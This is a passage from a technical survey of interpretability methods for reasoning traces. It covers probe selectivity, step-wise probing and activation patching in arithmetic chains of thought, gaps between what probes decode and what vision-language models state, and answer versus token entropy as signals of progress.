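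In their comparison of layers, linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% vs. 96.6%), but selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 points vs. 26.0). The first layer's higher accuracy may have come from making individual words easier to recognise. Similarly, a probe's accuracy could fall slightly between two reasoning steps because the last word has become harder to identify, even if the fact itself is no harder to read.

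The control needs adjusting for reasoning steps. If a researcher gave each image a random colour label and tested the probe on new images, no probe could do better than chance, so the control would be uninformative. The random labels in the ELMo experiment were learnable because the same words appeared in training and testing. For the blocks, a researcher could assign a random colour to each word that can end a step. A high score would then show that the probe can identify the final word and map it to its label.

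*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, treats high selectivity as a sign that the states encode the property, but *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the control tasks used to measure selectivity look nothing like natural language. A word such as "love" can be a noun or a verb, but in the control task it always has the same tag, so a probe does best by memorising each word's tag.

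*Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that accuracy on a control task dropped substantially when a randomly initialised model replaced the trained one, so control accuracy depends on the states as well as on the probe. Selectivity, the difference between accuracy on the real task and on the control task, is therefore most useful for choosing between two probes on the same states. Across reasoning steps, both the states and the difficulty of the control task change, so researchers should report both accuracies and not only their difference.

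### Stack depth, truth values and arithmetic operations

*Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* trained probes on step-final states from three text-only models. For the task of closing a sequence of nested brackets, the probes were trained to predict the number of brackets still open after each step (the stack depth, from 0 to 10). For deciding whether a statement follows from a set of rules, the label was the final truth value, and for school arithmetic problems, it was the operation in each step (addition, subtraction or multiplication). The probes were logistic regressions with the kind of penalty described above, trained on 80% of the data and tested on the rest.

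| Model | Stack depth | Truth value | Operation type |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | 81.1% | 91.7% | 81.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 74.9% | 91.8% | 71.2% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 82.0% | 91.7% | 74.2% |

Each probe covers one layer and pools the states from all steps, so these accuracies do not show how performance changes from step to step. Pooling also means that a probe could score above chance using only position in the trace, because the depth of nested brackets tends to be greatest in the middle of a sequence.

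A bigger difficulty is that each step of the bracket traces gives the current depth as a number, and the labels come from the steps themselves. A program that read that number would score 100%, well above any of the probes. Arithmetic steps likewise usually show the operation as a symbol. The results show that some of this written information is linearly readable from the models' states, but not that the models track it independently of the text. The same caveat applies to the contrast between Gemma's 82.0% on stack depth and its score of zero on the bracket task itself.

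A different concern with the truth-value probes is that steps from the same problem may appear in both the training and test sets. The description of the split does not rule this out. Because every step of a trace has the same label, a probe could then recognise a problem from its invented names and reproduce the label it learned. The three models' scores are also within 0.1 points of one another, which would fit a common cause in the data, such as leakage or an uneven class balance. A majority-class baseline would help to distinguish between these explanations.

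### Dating an answer in multi-step arithmetic

*LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT* (Kudo, Aoki and colleagues, 2026) presents the most informative step-wise probes so far, which test when text-only models work out each part of an arithmetic problem. A typical problem gives A = 2 + B and B = 3 + 4 and asks for A. The model copies the equations, writes B = 7, substitutes 7 for B and writes A = 9. Examples in the prompt teach the model this format.

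Kudo and colleagues trained a separate linear probe for every token position, layer and variable. Each probe predicts a digit from 0 to 9. They used 10,000 problems for training and 2,000 for testing, and no equation appeared in both sets. All problems of one difficulty level have the same format, so each position plays the same role in every trace, and probes at late positions are applied to the same problems as probes at early ones.

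Kudo and colleagues counted a value as decodable from the first position at which the best layer's probe accuracy exceeded 90%. For Qwen2.5-7B on problems like this one, probe accuracy never exceeded 50.5% for B or 17.9% for A before the model began generating text. It reached 100% for both during the trace, for B in the equation that gives its value and for A in the final equation. All nine models tested showed this order. On harder problems with three calculations, Qwen2.5-7B's values became decodable in the order the solution required them.

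The low figure for A before the trace looks like a baseline. Five of the nine models have exactly 17.8%, which suggests that their probes did no better than guessing the most common digit. The 50.5% for B, however, shows that the value was already partly readable while the model was processing the problem, which the 90% threshold does not capture.

For Qwen2.5-7B, probe accuracy for B crosses the threshold at position 16, and the model writes the digit at position 17. The model predicts that digit from its state at position 16, so high probe accuracy there is almost guaranteed if the model writes the correct value. The crossing marks when the model is ready to write B, but B could have been present earlier in a form that a linear probe cannot detect.

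A variation on the experiment separates writing a value from computing it somewhat better. Kudo and colleagues had Qwen2.5-7B write only the final value of A, which it got right in 77.8% of problems. The probes for B still reached 69.1% accuracy before the answer and 79.2% from the answer onward. Both figures are too low for B to count as decodable under the 90% rule, but they indicate that the model often had a readable value for B without writing it.

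Another variation added an equation that the answer did not require. Probe accuracy for the unneeded variable peaked at 43.7% before the trace and 23.7% during it. Kudo and colleagues suggest that the model avoids computing values it does not need. The equation stayed in the prompt throughout, so the probe's low accuracy does not mean that the model had lost access to the information.

They then used activation patching to test whether the hidden states affected the answer. They copied states from a run on one problem into a run on another and checked whether the second run produced the first problem's value. Each copied block covered one equation and four layers, and they repeated the test on 2,000 problems for Qwen2.5-7B. The final answer depended strongly on states in the trace and only slightly on states in the problem statement.

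Copying the states where the trace repeats B's equation changed the value the model wrote for B. Copying the states at the same equation in the problem statement, where probe accuracy had risen to about 50%, had almost no effect. For Qwen2.5-7B, the partly readable value in the problem statement therefore does not seem to be the source of the value in the trace. In some models from other families, copying the states at the problem statement had a weak effect. Kudo and colleagues conclude that the written reasoning is faithful to the computation in these arithmetic tasks, but they acknowledge that the copied states also carry other information, so the intervention does not perfectly isolate the value.

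### Visual facts at successive steps

No published study seems to have trained linear probes for visual facts at successive steps of a vision-language model's written reasoning. *Investigating Relational Reasoning in VLMs* (2026) trained logistic-regression probes for colour, shape and count in Qwen3-VL-4B, but on attention maps averaged over five steps, so it cannot compare one step with the next. *Encoded but Unused* probes for visual evidence once per layer, not at each reasoning step. *How VLMs Plan What's Next* follows a model through successive answers as it names the panels of an image, but tests the model's progress by patching states rather than with probes. Tian and colleagues found that attention to the image dropped markedly as reasoning continued, but this does not show that visual facts became harder to decode.

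Arithmetic problems in text cannot fill this gap, because every fact in them is already in words, whereas a vision-language model can return to the image for something it has never written down. For a first study, a fact that the model needs only at the end would be a better label than the fifth block's colour, which most traces would list at once. For example, the question could be how many of the blue blocks are striped, with a prompt that leads the model to mention stripes only in its last step. A probe for the stripes on the fifth block could not then rely on the text of the earlier steps. A colour that the question never needs would be a less suitable label, since the probes might fail on it as they did on the unneeded variable in the arithmetic problems.

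## Information a probe can read but the model does not state

In several experiments, a linear probe identified a fact about an image far more reliably than the model did when asked. This gap can occur without any loss of information, because a probe's success and a model's answer measure different properties.

### Decodable, used and stated

A fact is decodable if a probe can predict it on new examples. The model uses the fact if changing that information in the model's state would change what the model does next. The model states the fact if its output gives the fact correctly, which depends partly on how someone asks.

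A probe can decode a fact that the model does not use. Suppose one number in a hidden state is +1 when the table under the blocks is wooden and −1 when it is not, and every later layer multiplies that number by zero. A probe can then read the table's material perfectly, even though the material cannot affect the answer.

A model can also use a fact that it cannot state. For example, a model might correctly answer whether a row has more blue blocks than red ones by comparing two counts in its hidden states. Changing the blue count changes its answer. But when asked how many blue blocks there are, it gives the wrong number, because its later layers can turn the count into "yes" or "no" but not into a numeral. Both examples are invented.

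A model can also state something that a particular probe cannot read. Vompa, Tammet and Vaishnav (2025), in *Beyond the Linear Separability Ceiling*, showed models six images that share a concept, six that do not, and one more to sort into either group. They averaged the final-layer hidden states at each image's positions and assigned the last image to the group with the more similar average. For Gemma3 27B, this classifier was right 50.0% of the time, no better than chance, while the model was right 93.2% of the time. The same classifier was right 88.6% of the time when applied to the vectors from the image encoder. The answer may have been at a text position by the final layer, or in a form that averaging destroys.

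### When the scorer reads the wrong token

*Reasoning Instructions Can Break Answer Decoding in Vision–Language Models* shows how easily a model can appear to lose an answer. It tested Qwen2.5-VL-7B on all 4,241 test questions in ScienceQA, a multiple-choice benchmark of school science in which about half the questions come with an image. It obtained answers in three ways:

- Direct: the prompt ends after the answer choices, and the scorer picks the option letter with the highest probability as the next token.
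- CoT-prefix: the prompt also includes "Let me think step by step.", but the scorer still picks a letter at the very next token, before the model has written any reasoning. (CoT stands for chain of thought.)
- Free CoT: the prompt includes the same sentence, the model writes out its reasoning, and the scorer extracts the answer from the finished text.

For each of the two conditions without generated text, the researchers also trained a linear probe on the final layer's hidden state at the last input position. Both probes are of the type described earlier, with about 18,000 parameters each. The researchers trained them on questions with images from the official training set and tested them on the full test set.

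| Condition | Accuracy at the next token | Probe accuracy on the same state | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 80.76% | 84.27% | 3.51 points |
| CoT-prefix | 45.48% | 78.94% | 33.46 points |

Free CoT was 75.24% accurate, counting 215 outputs without a recognisable choice as errors. Excluding those outputs, accuracy was about 79%.

A probe trained on the correct answers may have an advantage over the model in any condition. The study therefore subtracts the difference under direct prompting from the difference under CoT-prefix scoring:

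Γ = (probe accuracy − next-token accuracy)_CoT-prefix − (probe accuracy − next-token accuracy)_Direct

This condition gap is 33.46 − 3.51 = 29.95 points. It is large because the added sentence reduced the measured accuracy by 35.28 points but the probe's accuracy by only 5.33.

The apparent loss comes from a mismatch between the prompt and the scoring. The added sentence calls for an explanation, which might begin with "First" or "Let", but the scorer compares only the option letters. On the questions with images, the combined probability of common opening words like these rose from about 4% to 15%, while that of the letters fell about fourteenfold. The score is low because the scorer reads a letter where the model is about to write a sentence, so it does not show that the model could no longer answer the question.

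The letters' low total probability cannot explain the errors by itself, because the scorer compares the letters only with one another. Their ranking by probability also changed. When the researchers shuffled the contents of the options five times, CoT-prefix scoring chose the first option, A, an average of 93.54% of the time, compared with 51.71% under direct prompting. CoT-prefix scoring achieved 45.78% accuracy, while always choosing A would have achieved 40.0%. Because the first option was always labelled A, the experiment does not separate a preference for the letter from a preference for the position.

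Small changes in wording greatly altered the effect. With "Reasoning:" in place of the longer sentence, next-token accuracy was 77.18%. The effect also varied across models and benchmarks. The same model's accuracy fell from 82.48% to 28.47% on AI2D, a set of questions about diagrams, but rose from 93.31% to 99.11% on MMBench, a general benchmark. LLaVA-1.5-7B lost only about 3 points on the ScienceQA questions with images. The researchers trained no probes for these comparisons, so the evidence that the answer remained decodable comes from one model on one benchmark.

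### Blinkers and pedestrians

Ordinary photographs can make a probe look better than it is. If pedestrians usually appear near pavements, a probe for pedestrians might detect the pavement instead. *Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving* (Theodoridis, Mohandas and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by using a driving simulator to create counterfactual images, which differ only in the fact being probed. In one set, a truck has its left or right blinker on. In another, a pedestrian walks left or right. Other sets vary whether an object is present, how many objects there are, or which side of the road a pedestrian is on.

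The tests covered six versions of small models, each with fewer than 4 billion parameters. For each possible answer and distance, most datasets had 400 training images and 50 test images, with the test images coming from a different simulated town. The models received a list of possible answers and had to reply with one word in a single pass. The probes read the final layer's state at the last position, which the model also uses to choose its reply.

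The table shows some of the results at a distance of 5 metres, where guessing would score 50%. VST-3B is a model trained for spatial tasks, and the table includes its results before and after a further stage of reinforcement learning (RL).

| Model | Question | Model's answers | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3.5-2B | Which blinker is on? | 50.0% | 99.9% |
| Ovis2.5-2B | Which blinker is on? | 100.0% | 100.0% |
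| VST-3B before RL | Which blinker is on? | 58.0% | 98.1% |
| VST-3B after RL | Which blinker is on? | 81.0% | 99.7% |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | Which way is the pedestrian walking? | 45.0% | 60.5% |

Theodoridis and colleagues call InternVL3.5's result on the blinkers a cognitive failure, meaning that the final state linearly encodes the fact but the model answers wrongly. In what they call a perceptual failure, the final state does not linearly encode the fact. Their clearest example of a perceptual failure is the pedestrian's direction. All six versions answered 45% to 53% of these questions correctly, and the probes reached only 60.5% to 66.7% accuracy.

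The term "perceptual failure" can be misleading, because the image encoder may still have captured the pedestrian's direction. For some models, probes on the image encoder could partly read the direction at 5 metres when given separate averages for the left and right parts of the image. Theodoridis and colleagues therefore consider the language model the main bottleneck for direction at short distances.

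Results from the two versions of VST-3B suggest that training can improve a model's answers without making a fact much easier to decode. After reinforcement learning, accuracy on the blinkers rose by 23 points, while the probe's score rose by less than 2. The probe had little room to improve, but the model's earlier errors did not come from a lack of linearly readable information.

What a model can state also depends on the prompt. Ovis2.5 identified the correct blinker in every test image when the prompt listed "Left" and "Right" as possible answers. Its accuracy on the same images fell to 50.0% when the prompt contained only the question and the researchers compared the probabilities of the two words.

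One possible cause of the wrong answers is that the model splits probability among words with similar meanings. It might give "no" answers more probability in total but spread it across "No", "none" and "neither", so that "Yes" becomes the most likely single token. In many cases, a classifier that could combine a few such alternatives almost closed the gap between the model and the probe. For InternVL3.5 on the blinkers, where the gap is the widest in the table, the classifier improved accuracy only slightly and relied on unrelated tokens, so that gap remains unexplained.

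High accuracy from both the model and the probe does not show that the model uses the direction the probe found. DriveFusionQA, a model adapted for driving, counted pedestrians correctly in 83.4% of images, and the probe scored 82.2%. But when Theodoridis and colleagues shifted the model's states along the probe's direction from one pedestrian to two, the model's description changed as intended in only 3 of 38 cases. They did not search thoroughly for the best way to shift the states, so the model may still use that information.

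### Documents and charts

Larger models show similar gaps. In *Responses Fall Short of Understanding*, Kawasaki, Tanaka and Nishida (2026) drew a red box around part of a document page and asked Qwen2.5-VL 32B whether the boxed region was, for example, a title. A probe identified the correct answer 92.89% of the time, while the model answered correctly 66.50% of the time.

That comparison probably exaggerates the usual gap. The probe's figure comes from its best layer. Kawasaki and colleagues also kept only questions that a smaller model from the same family had answered incorrectly, which removed 78% of the original examples across their tasks. These questions are likely to be unusually hard for the larger model too, while the probe was trained on questions selected the same way.

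In charts, information can be lost as soon as the model writes down the data points. *Diagnosing Bottlenecks in Data Visualization Understanding by Vision-Language Models* (Tartaglini, Grant and colleagues, 2025) tested models on reading the coordinates of points in scatter plots. Probes could read the positions with 100% accuracy from the image encoders of all three models, but the coordinates that LLaMA-3.2 listed fell from 91% accurate in the simplest plots to 20% in more crowded ones. Giving the model the correct coordinates substantially improved its answers to later questions about the plots, so many of its errors began with the list rather than with the calculations that followed.

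### From a single pass to a curve over steps

All these experiments probe states from a single pass and compare layers, prompts or models, but none compares successive reasoning steps. Some of the models in the chart study wrote out their reasoning, but the study did not probe it step by step. The results therefore cannot show whether the gap between what probes can read and what the model answers grows or shrinks as a reasoning trace gets longer.

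They do show that a large gap can exist before any reasoning. Suppose a probe reads the fifth block's colour correctly for 95% of images after step 4, but the model names it correctly for only 60%. If the figures were already 95% and 60% before step 1, the reasoning would not have caused the gap. A researcher needs both measurements at the start of the trace to distinguish this case from one in which something went wrong at step 4.

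The prompt study suggests that measured accuracy could also depend on the wording just before a cut. If a researcher cuts one trace after "Let me check the row again" and another after "So the answer is", the model is about to continue its explanation in the first and about to answer in the second. Accuracy based on the next-token probabilities of the option letters could therefore be higher at the second cut even if the model had the same information at both. Adding the same cue at every cut, as Sánchez Villegas and colleagues do with "Answer:", reduces this problem. *Reasoning Instructions Can Break Answer Decoding in Vision–Language Models* found that such cues worked well when the scorer read the answer immediately, although it did not test them in the middle of a trace.

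### Could the probe be working out the answer?

An objection to all these comparisons is that the probe is trained on correct answers, so it might combine facts in the hidden state into an answer that the model never computed.

Even a linear probe can do this. Suppose a hidden state contains five numbers, one for each block, which are 1 if the block is blue and 0 if it is not. Let s be their sum. A linear classifier can give each possible count k the score

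k·s − k²/2

If two blocks are blue, the scores for one, two, three and four are 1.5, 2, 1.5 and 0, so the probe correctly chooses two. The probe computes this count from the blocks' colours, which may be all the model has recorded. A curve over steps would then show the count as decodable from the first step, even if the model did not count the blue blocks until the third.

One reply is that a linear probe has too little capacity to work out much of the answer itself. This is more convincing for some tasks than for others. A linear probe can add numbers but cannot multiply them, which is why it failed to tell whether two blocks matched in the earlier example. In ScienceQA, the correct letter depends on both the content of the answer and its position among the options. If the state represented the two separately, a linear probe could not generally combine them to find the letter. Its 78.94%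 accuracy after the added sentence therefore suggests that the model had already done much of the combining, though regularities shared by the training and test questions could also have helped the probe.

The study's other checks do less to answer the objection. On a smaller sample, shuffling hidden states between questions reduced the probe's accuracy from 86.25% to 33.75%, which is close to chance. This rules out the possibility that the probe had only learned which answer letters are common. But a probe that worked out each answer itself from the hidden state would also fail if given the state for a different question.

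The condition gap has the same weakness. If the probe could compute the answers under both prompts, its accuracy would stay high while the model's next-token accuracy fell, and the gap would be large. Using 3,000 examples to retrain the final step that converts hidden states into token probabilities raised CoT-prefix accuracy from 45.48% to 70.90%. But the retrained step is also a linear readout trained on correct answers, so the same objection applies.

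Free CoT provides evidence without a trained probe. The model recovered most of its accuracy when it could write out its reasoning, so the added sentence had not removed its ability to answer. However, the model could have worked out the answer while writing, so this result does not show that the answer was already present in the state the probe read.

Control tasks, such as Hewitt and Liang's random word labels, measure how well a probe can memorise and are less useful for detecting a probe that computes the answer itself. The probe that counts blue blocks needs only a simple rule, so it could do well on the real task and badly on random labels. The difference between the two scores would then look like evidence that the model had encoded the count, even though the probe had done the counting.

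Comparing the same kind of probe across layers is often more informative. In the traffic study, probes on averaged image states could barely identify the active blinker anywhere in the image encoder. For most models at short distances, accuracy then rose from about 55% to 95% within one or two middle layers of the language model. The probes had the same design at each of these layers, so the rise reflects a change in the model's states.

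The low encoder scores need careful interpretation, because averaging over the whole image discards most information about left and right. When Theodoridis and colleagues averaged the left and right parts separately, a probe on Ovis2.5's encoder reached about 92%. Because they had divided the image in advance, part of the work of finding the blinker happened outside the model, and the probe only had to compare the two parts.

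A further check would be to compare the probe's errors with the model's. In ScienceQA, a probe that reads the model's own answer should often select the same wrong option that the model selects under direct prompting. A probe that computes the answer itself would be less likely to do so. Difficult questions would cause some errors in either case, so the check should compare which wrong options the probe and the model select, not just how often both are wrong.

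## Entropy over the answers and entropy over the next word

A probe trained on correct answers may compute an answer that the model never computed. Answer entropy avoids this problem because it needs neither a trained classifier nor an answer key, but without an answer key it cannot show whether the model favours the right answer. Many papers also use "entropy" for a different quantity, the model's uncertainty about the next word, and the main results on visual reasoning concern this next-word entropy.

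### Certainty without correctness

Let p(a) be the probability that the model gives to answer a after a prefix. The answer entropy is

H(A) = −Σ_a p(a) log₂ p(a)

where the sum runs over the possible answers and an answer with zero probability adds nothing. In the blocks question, where B is correct, four possible distributions give these values:

| A | B | C | D | Answer entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
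| 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 2 bits |
| 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 1.36 bits |
| 0.01 | 0.97 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.24 bits |
| 0.97 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.24 bits |

Entropy falls by the same amount, about 1.1 bits, whether the model settles on the right answer (second row to third) or on a miscount (second row to fourth), so the two traces look the same on an entropy curve.

A correction can raise the entropy and so look like a setback. Suppose the model starts with the probabilities in the fourth row, then detects the second blue block and gives A and B 45% each and C and D 5% each. The entropy rises from 0.24 to 1.47 bits, although the probability of the correct answer has risen from 1% to 45%.

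### Stopping the model or letting it finish

A researcher can obtain the answer distribution in two ways. One is to force an answer after each step, as Sánchez Villegas and colleagues did with the cue "Answer:" for their answer-probability curves. The other is to have the model continue its reasoning from the same prefix many times, with each continuation called a rollout, and count the final answers.

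A forced answer shows what the model would answer if it had to stop reasoning now, while rollouts show which answers it reaches if it continues. After the first sentence of the blocks trace, the model has listed the colours but not counted them. Its forced answers might be evenly spread, giving an entropy of 2 bits. If 15 of 16 rollouts from the same point end in answer B, their entropy is only 0.34 bits. Both values would be correct, because the model is not ready to answer yet but would usually reach the same answer if it kept reasoning.

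Forced answers take little compute. A ten-step trace needs ten short extra passes, and the model can reuse the states it has already stored. With 16 rollouts per step, the same trace needs 160 continuations. Gonzàlez I Català, Montañez and colleagues (2026) used 16 rollouts per prefix with text-only models in *The Stepwise Informativeness Assumption*, and their experiments took on the order of 1,000 hours on A100 graphics processors.

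The cue can distort a forced answer. As in the ScienceQA experiments, a model that was about to write an explanation may give the first option a very high probability, which lowers the entropy for reasons unrelated to the blocks. Shuffling the options and averaging each answer's probability across the orderings reduces this effect. Reporting the letters' total probability before rescaling also helps. If that total was 1%, a rescaled value of 97% for B corresponds to an original probability of only 0.97%.

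Entropy estimated from a finite sample of rollouts tends to be too low. For four equally likely answers, the estimate from 16 rollouts is too low by about 0.14 bits on average. The error is larger for open-ended questions. If 40 numerical answers are equally likely, the true entropy is 5.3 bits, but the estimate from 16 rollouts can be at most 4 bits. Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues acknowledge this bias and consider the estimate good enough for comparing trends.

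The entropy estimate also depends on the generation settings. Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues limited generation to 600 tokens and put every output without a readable answer into a "null" category. If all 16 rollouts reached the limit before answering, the estimate would be zero bits, the same as for a model that always gave one answer. They also sampled at a temperature of 0.7, which favours likely words more than the model's unadjusted probabilities do.

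### Answers in free text

Without answer options, a model can phrase the same answer in many ways. It might answer the blocks question with "2", "two" or "There are two blue blocks". If each form has a probability of one third, the entropy over the exact strings is 1.58 bits, but the entropy over the count is zero. The researcher therefore has to group the answers by meaning, add the probabilities within each group, and calculate the entropy over the groups.

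Numbers are fairly easy to group. Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues used fixed rules to convert them to a standard form. For longer answers, some earlier methods cluster sampled outputs by meaning, as Raghu and Pandev (2026) note in *Don't Blink*, a study of visual reasoning.

Merging groups can only lower the entropy or leave it unchanged, so the grouping rule affects the result. If the question were what colour the fifth block is, a rule that merged "teal" with "blue" would hide any disagreement between them. The same rule has to apply at every step, because a change in grouping could bend the entropy curve. When the forced answers are free text, there is usually no short list of probabilities to read, so the researcher has to sample several short answers after each prefix and group those.

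### Why the average curve falls

Suppose a researcher uses rollouts, so that A is the answer the model eventually gives. Let c be the current prefix and s a possible next step, which the model writes with probability p(s|c). Every rollout from c goes through some next step, so

p(a|c) = Σ_s p(s|c) p(a|c,s)

The current answer distribution is thus a weighted average of the distributions that could come next. An average of several distributions is at least as spread out as they are on average, which gives

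H(A|c) ≥ Σ_s p(s|c) H(A|c,s)

The difference between the two sides is the mutual information between the next step and the eventual answer. Mutual information is never negative, so conditioning never raises entropy on average.

For example, suppose that after the second sentence of the blocks trace, 90% of rollouts end with B and 10% with A. The entropy is 0.47 bits. The model next writes "Two blocks are blue" with a probability of 80%, after which it always answers B. Otherwise it writes "Let me check the last block", after which it answers A or B equally often. The entropy falls to zero in the first case and rises to 1 bit in the second, so entropy can rise within a single trace. The average entropy after the step is 0.2 bits, down from 0.47.

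This calculation doesn't use the correct answer, so an average fall in rollout entropy is not evidence of good reasoning. A model that ignored the image and picked one of the four letters at random in its last sentence would start at 2 bits, end at zero, and be right 25% of the time.

The probability of the correct answer, by contrast, stays the same on average after the next step, because the first equation also holds when a is the correct answer. In the example, B has 90% before the step and 0.8 × 100% + 0.2 × 50% = 90% on average after it. Rollouts from the start of a trace already include all the reasoning the model will do, so the average curve for the correct answer is flat even if reasoning helps. Comparing rollouts with forced answers at the start would show that benefit.

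Answer entropy is guaranteed to fall on average only if the researcher samples the traces and the rollouts in the same way and averages over all the traces. The guarantee does not apply to correct and incorrect traces separately. In the example, every trace that ends with A goes through "Let me check the last block", so the average for those traces rises from 0.47 bits to 1 bit. Dropping traces as they finish can also raise the average, because the harder problems remain.

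Forced answers have no such guarantee. Each one interrupts the model at a different point, so the distribution after one step need not be an average of the distributions after the next. In principle, a model could give B a probability of 97% when forced to answer after the first sentence, then split evenly between A and B after the second sentence in every trace. A fall in forced-answer entropy is therefore a finding about the model, but it does not show that the answer has improved.

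The inequality holds for any distribution over solutions and answers, which is enough to explain why uncertainty about the answer would fall on average in human-written solutions too. Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues also expect this fall, but they base their expectation on research into how language conveys information piece by piece.

### When lower entropy means a better answer

Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues give a condition under which falling entropy would indicate progress. Their Stepwise Informativeness Assumption considers only the steps that lower the answer entropy. It requires the logarithm of the correct answer's probability to rise on average over those steps:

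E[log p(a*|c,s) − log p(a*|c) | entropy falls] ≥ ε > 0

Here a* is the correct answer, and ε can differ between steps. The blocks example meets the condition because the probability of B rises from 90% to 100% whenever the entropy falls. If A were the correct answer, the same model and entropies would violate the condition, because the probability of A would drop from 10% to zero. Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues prove that lower entropy alone does not imply that the correct answer becomes more probable, so the condition is an extra assumption.

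The condition concerns whether gains in the log-probability of the correct answer coincide with falls in entropy. It does not require overall progress. Under rollouts, the average probability of the correct answer stays constant, so the average of its logarithm cannot rise. Gains in the steps that lower entropy must therefore come with losses in other steps.

Testing the condition directly would have taken too much computation, so Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues generated one trace per question and ran rollouts at regular intervals along it. Within each trace, they correlated the answer entropy with the surprisal of the correct answer, which is the negative logarithm of its probability. A positive correlation means the correct answer tends to become more likely as entropy falls. They averaged this correlation, called the alignment coefficient, over traces for 16 text-only models on four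 datasets: GSM8K and SVAMP (arithmetic word problems), ARC (multiple-choice science) and the algebra part of MATH (competition problems). The table gives some of the results.

| Model | Training | GSM8K | ARC | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | Pretraining only | −0.53 | −0.21 | −0.56 |
| Gemma-2-2B | Instruction-tuned | 0.52 | 0.58 | 0.21 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Pretraining only | −0.32 | −0.03 | −0.39 |
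| Llama-3.1-8B | Instruction-tuned | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.49 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Pretraining only | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.29 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Instruction-tuned | 0.87 | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| DeepSeek-R1-distilled-7B | Reasoning-trained | 0.80 | 0.78 | −0.77 |

For the six models studied in both pretrained and instruction-tuned versions, tuning raised the coefficient in 23 of 24 comparisons across the four datasets. Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues also fine-tuned the pretrained Gemma-2-2B on worked GSM8K solutions, and its coefficient went from negative to positive during training. But the pretrained Qwen2.5-14B did not have a low coefficient. The table also does not support the researchers' claim that reasoning-optimised models align best, because the tuned Qwen2.5-14B scored higher than the DeepSeek model on all four datasets.

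Part of the improvement could come from higher accuracy. Entropy falls towards zero when a trace settles on an answer, while surprisal falls towards zero if that answer is correct and rises if it is wrong. The correlation therefore tends to be positive for traces that settle on the correct answer and negative for those that settle on a wrong one. A more accurate model will usually have a higher average coefficient, even if its entropy is no more useful for telling good traces from bad ones.

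Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues attribute the low values on MATH to problems that exceed the models' abilities. That explanation is less convincing for DeepSeek-R1-distilled-7B and a Qwen model specialised in mathematics, the tuned models with the two lowest coefficients there. The 600-token limit may also explain the low values. If most rollouts from early prefixes reached the limit before giving an answer, they would all fall into the null category and entropy would be low. As later prefixes let more rollouts finish, entropy and the probability of the correct answer could rise together, producing a negative correlation.

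One control shows that prefix length does not explain the results. Shuffling the tokens within each prefix on 100 GSM8K problems reduced the DeepSeek model's coefficient from 0.80 to 0.02, and the coefficients of three other models to between −0.13 and 0. Using 32 rollouts instead of 16 changed the values much less. The researchers leave vision-language models to future work.

### Feeding in the true answer

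Guo (2025), in *Measuring Reasoning Utility in LLMs via Conditional Entropy Reduction*, tried a measurement that needs less computation, again with text only. Qwen2.5-32B and GPT-4o generated solutions to MATH problems, and Guo gave these solutions to a different model, Qwen3-8B. After each step, Guo fed that model the correct answer one token at a time, calculated the entropy of its next-token distribution at every position in the answer, and averaged these values. Guo calls this an oracle study because it requires the correct answer.

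The average entropy fell steadily as Qwen3-8B read more steps of correct solutions. For incorrect solutions, it stayed flat or rose in the subjects with lower accuracy. In the easier subjects it sometimes fell, but it stayed higher than for correct solutions.

The measure resembles the entropy of a forced answer but can differ from it considerably. Suppose the correct answer is 15 and Qwen3-8B assigns nearly all its probability to 12. Its entropy is near zero at the first digit and, once it is given the "1", near zero again at the second, where it predicts a "2". The measure would be low even though the model's answer is wrong. In other cases, the first tokens of the correct answer could remove uncertainty that the solution had left. The result that entropy falls on average does not apply here either, because Qwen3-8B did not generate the solutions.

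Guo also measured how much probability Qwen3-8B gave to the tokens of the correct answer. The cross-entropy on those tokens levelled off as the reasoning progressed and did not consistently separate correct from incorrect solutions. It was often lower for incorrect solutions, meaning that Qwen3-8B gave the correct answer a higher probability after reading faulty reasoning. Guo treats lower cross-entropy as greater confidence and concludes that confidence is a poor guide to correctness. But this cross-entropy only measures confidence in the correct answer, so the falling entropy does not seem to reflect growing support for that answer, which makes the entropy curves harder to interpret.

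The curves also compare solutions to different problems. Models fail more often on harder problems, where the answers may be longer expressions with more uncertain tokens. Incorrect solutions were also longer, and Guo used smooth interpolation to give every curve the same number of steps. The results show that entropy and correctness are correlated in this dataset, but they don't show that a faulty step stopped the entropy from falling.

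### Uncertainty about the next word

Token entropy applies the same formula to the model's distribution over its vocabulary:

H_t = −Σ_w p(w | image, question, earlier tokens) log₂ p(w | image, question, earlier tokens)

The sum covers every possible next token w, whether or not it affects the answer. If the next token is equally likely to be "So", "Thus" or "Therefore", the token entropy is 1.58 bits, even if all three lead to answer B. After "Now I will count the blue", the next word is almost certainly "blocks", so the token entropy is near zero, even if the model is equally likely to end with A or B.

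An exact relation connects the two quantities. Let T be the rest of the response, including the final answer A. Since T determines A,

H(T) = H(A) + H(T|A)

and H(T) equals the expected sum of the token entropies over the rest of the response. The last term is the uncertainty about wording and route that would remain if the answer were already known. In responses of 500 tokens with an average token entropy of 0.4 bits, the total is about 200 bits. With four options, at most 2 of those bits can concern the answer. Average token entropy may still be related to correctness, but it is mostly not a measure of doubt about the answer.

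### Opposite results in visual reasoning

Raghu and Pandev measured token entropy in three vision-language models trained to write reasoning before they answer. They used 300 questions from each of three benchmarks: MathVista, MMMU-Pro (expert-level questions with images) and HallusionBench (images designed to mislead). For each response, they averaged token entropy over the whole text and, separately, over the final answer. The table gives the means in bits for correct and incorrect responses. An asterisk marks a significant difference in the answer column (p < 0.05).

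| Model | Benchmark | Whole response: correct, incorrect | Answer only: correct, incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-2B | HallusionBench | 0.393, 0.687 | 0.137, 0.249* |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | MathVista | 0.462, 0.576 | 0.263, 0.278 |
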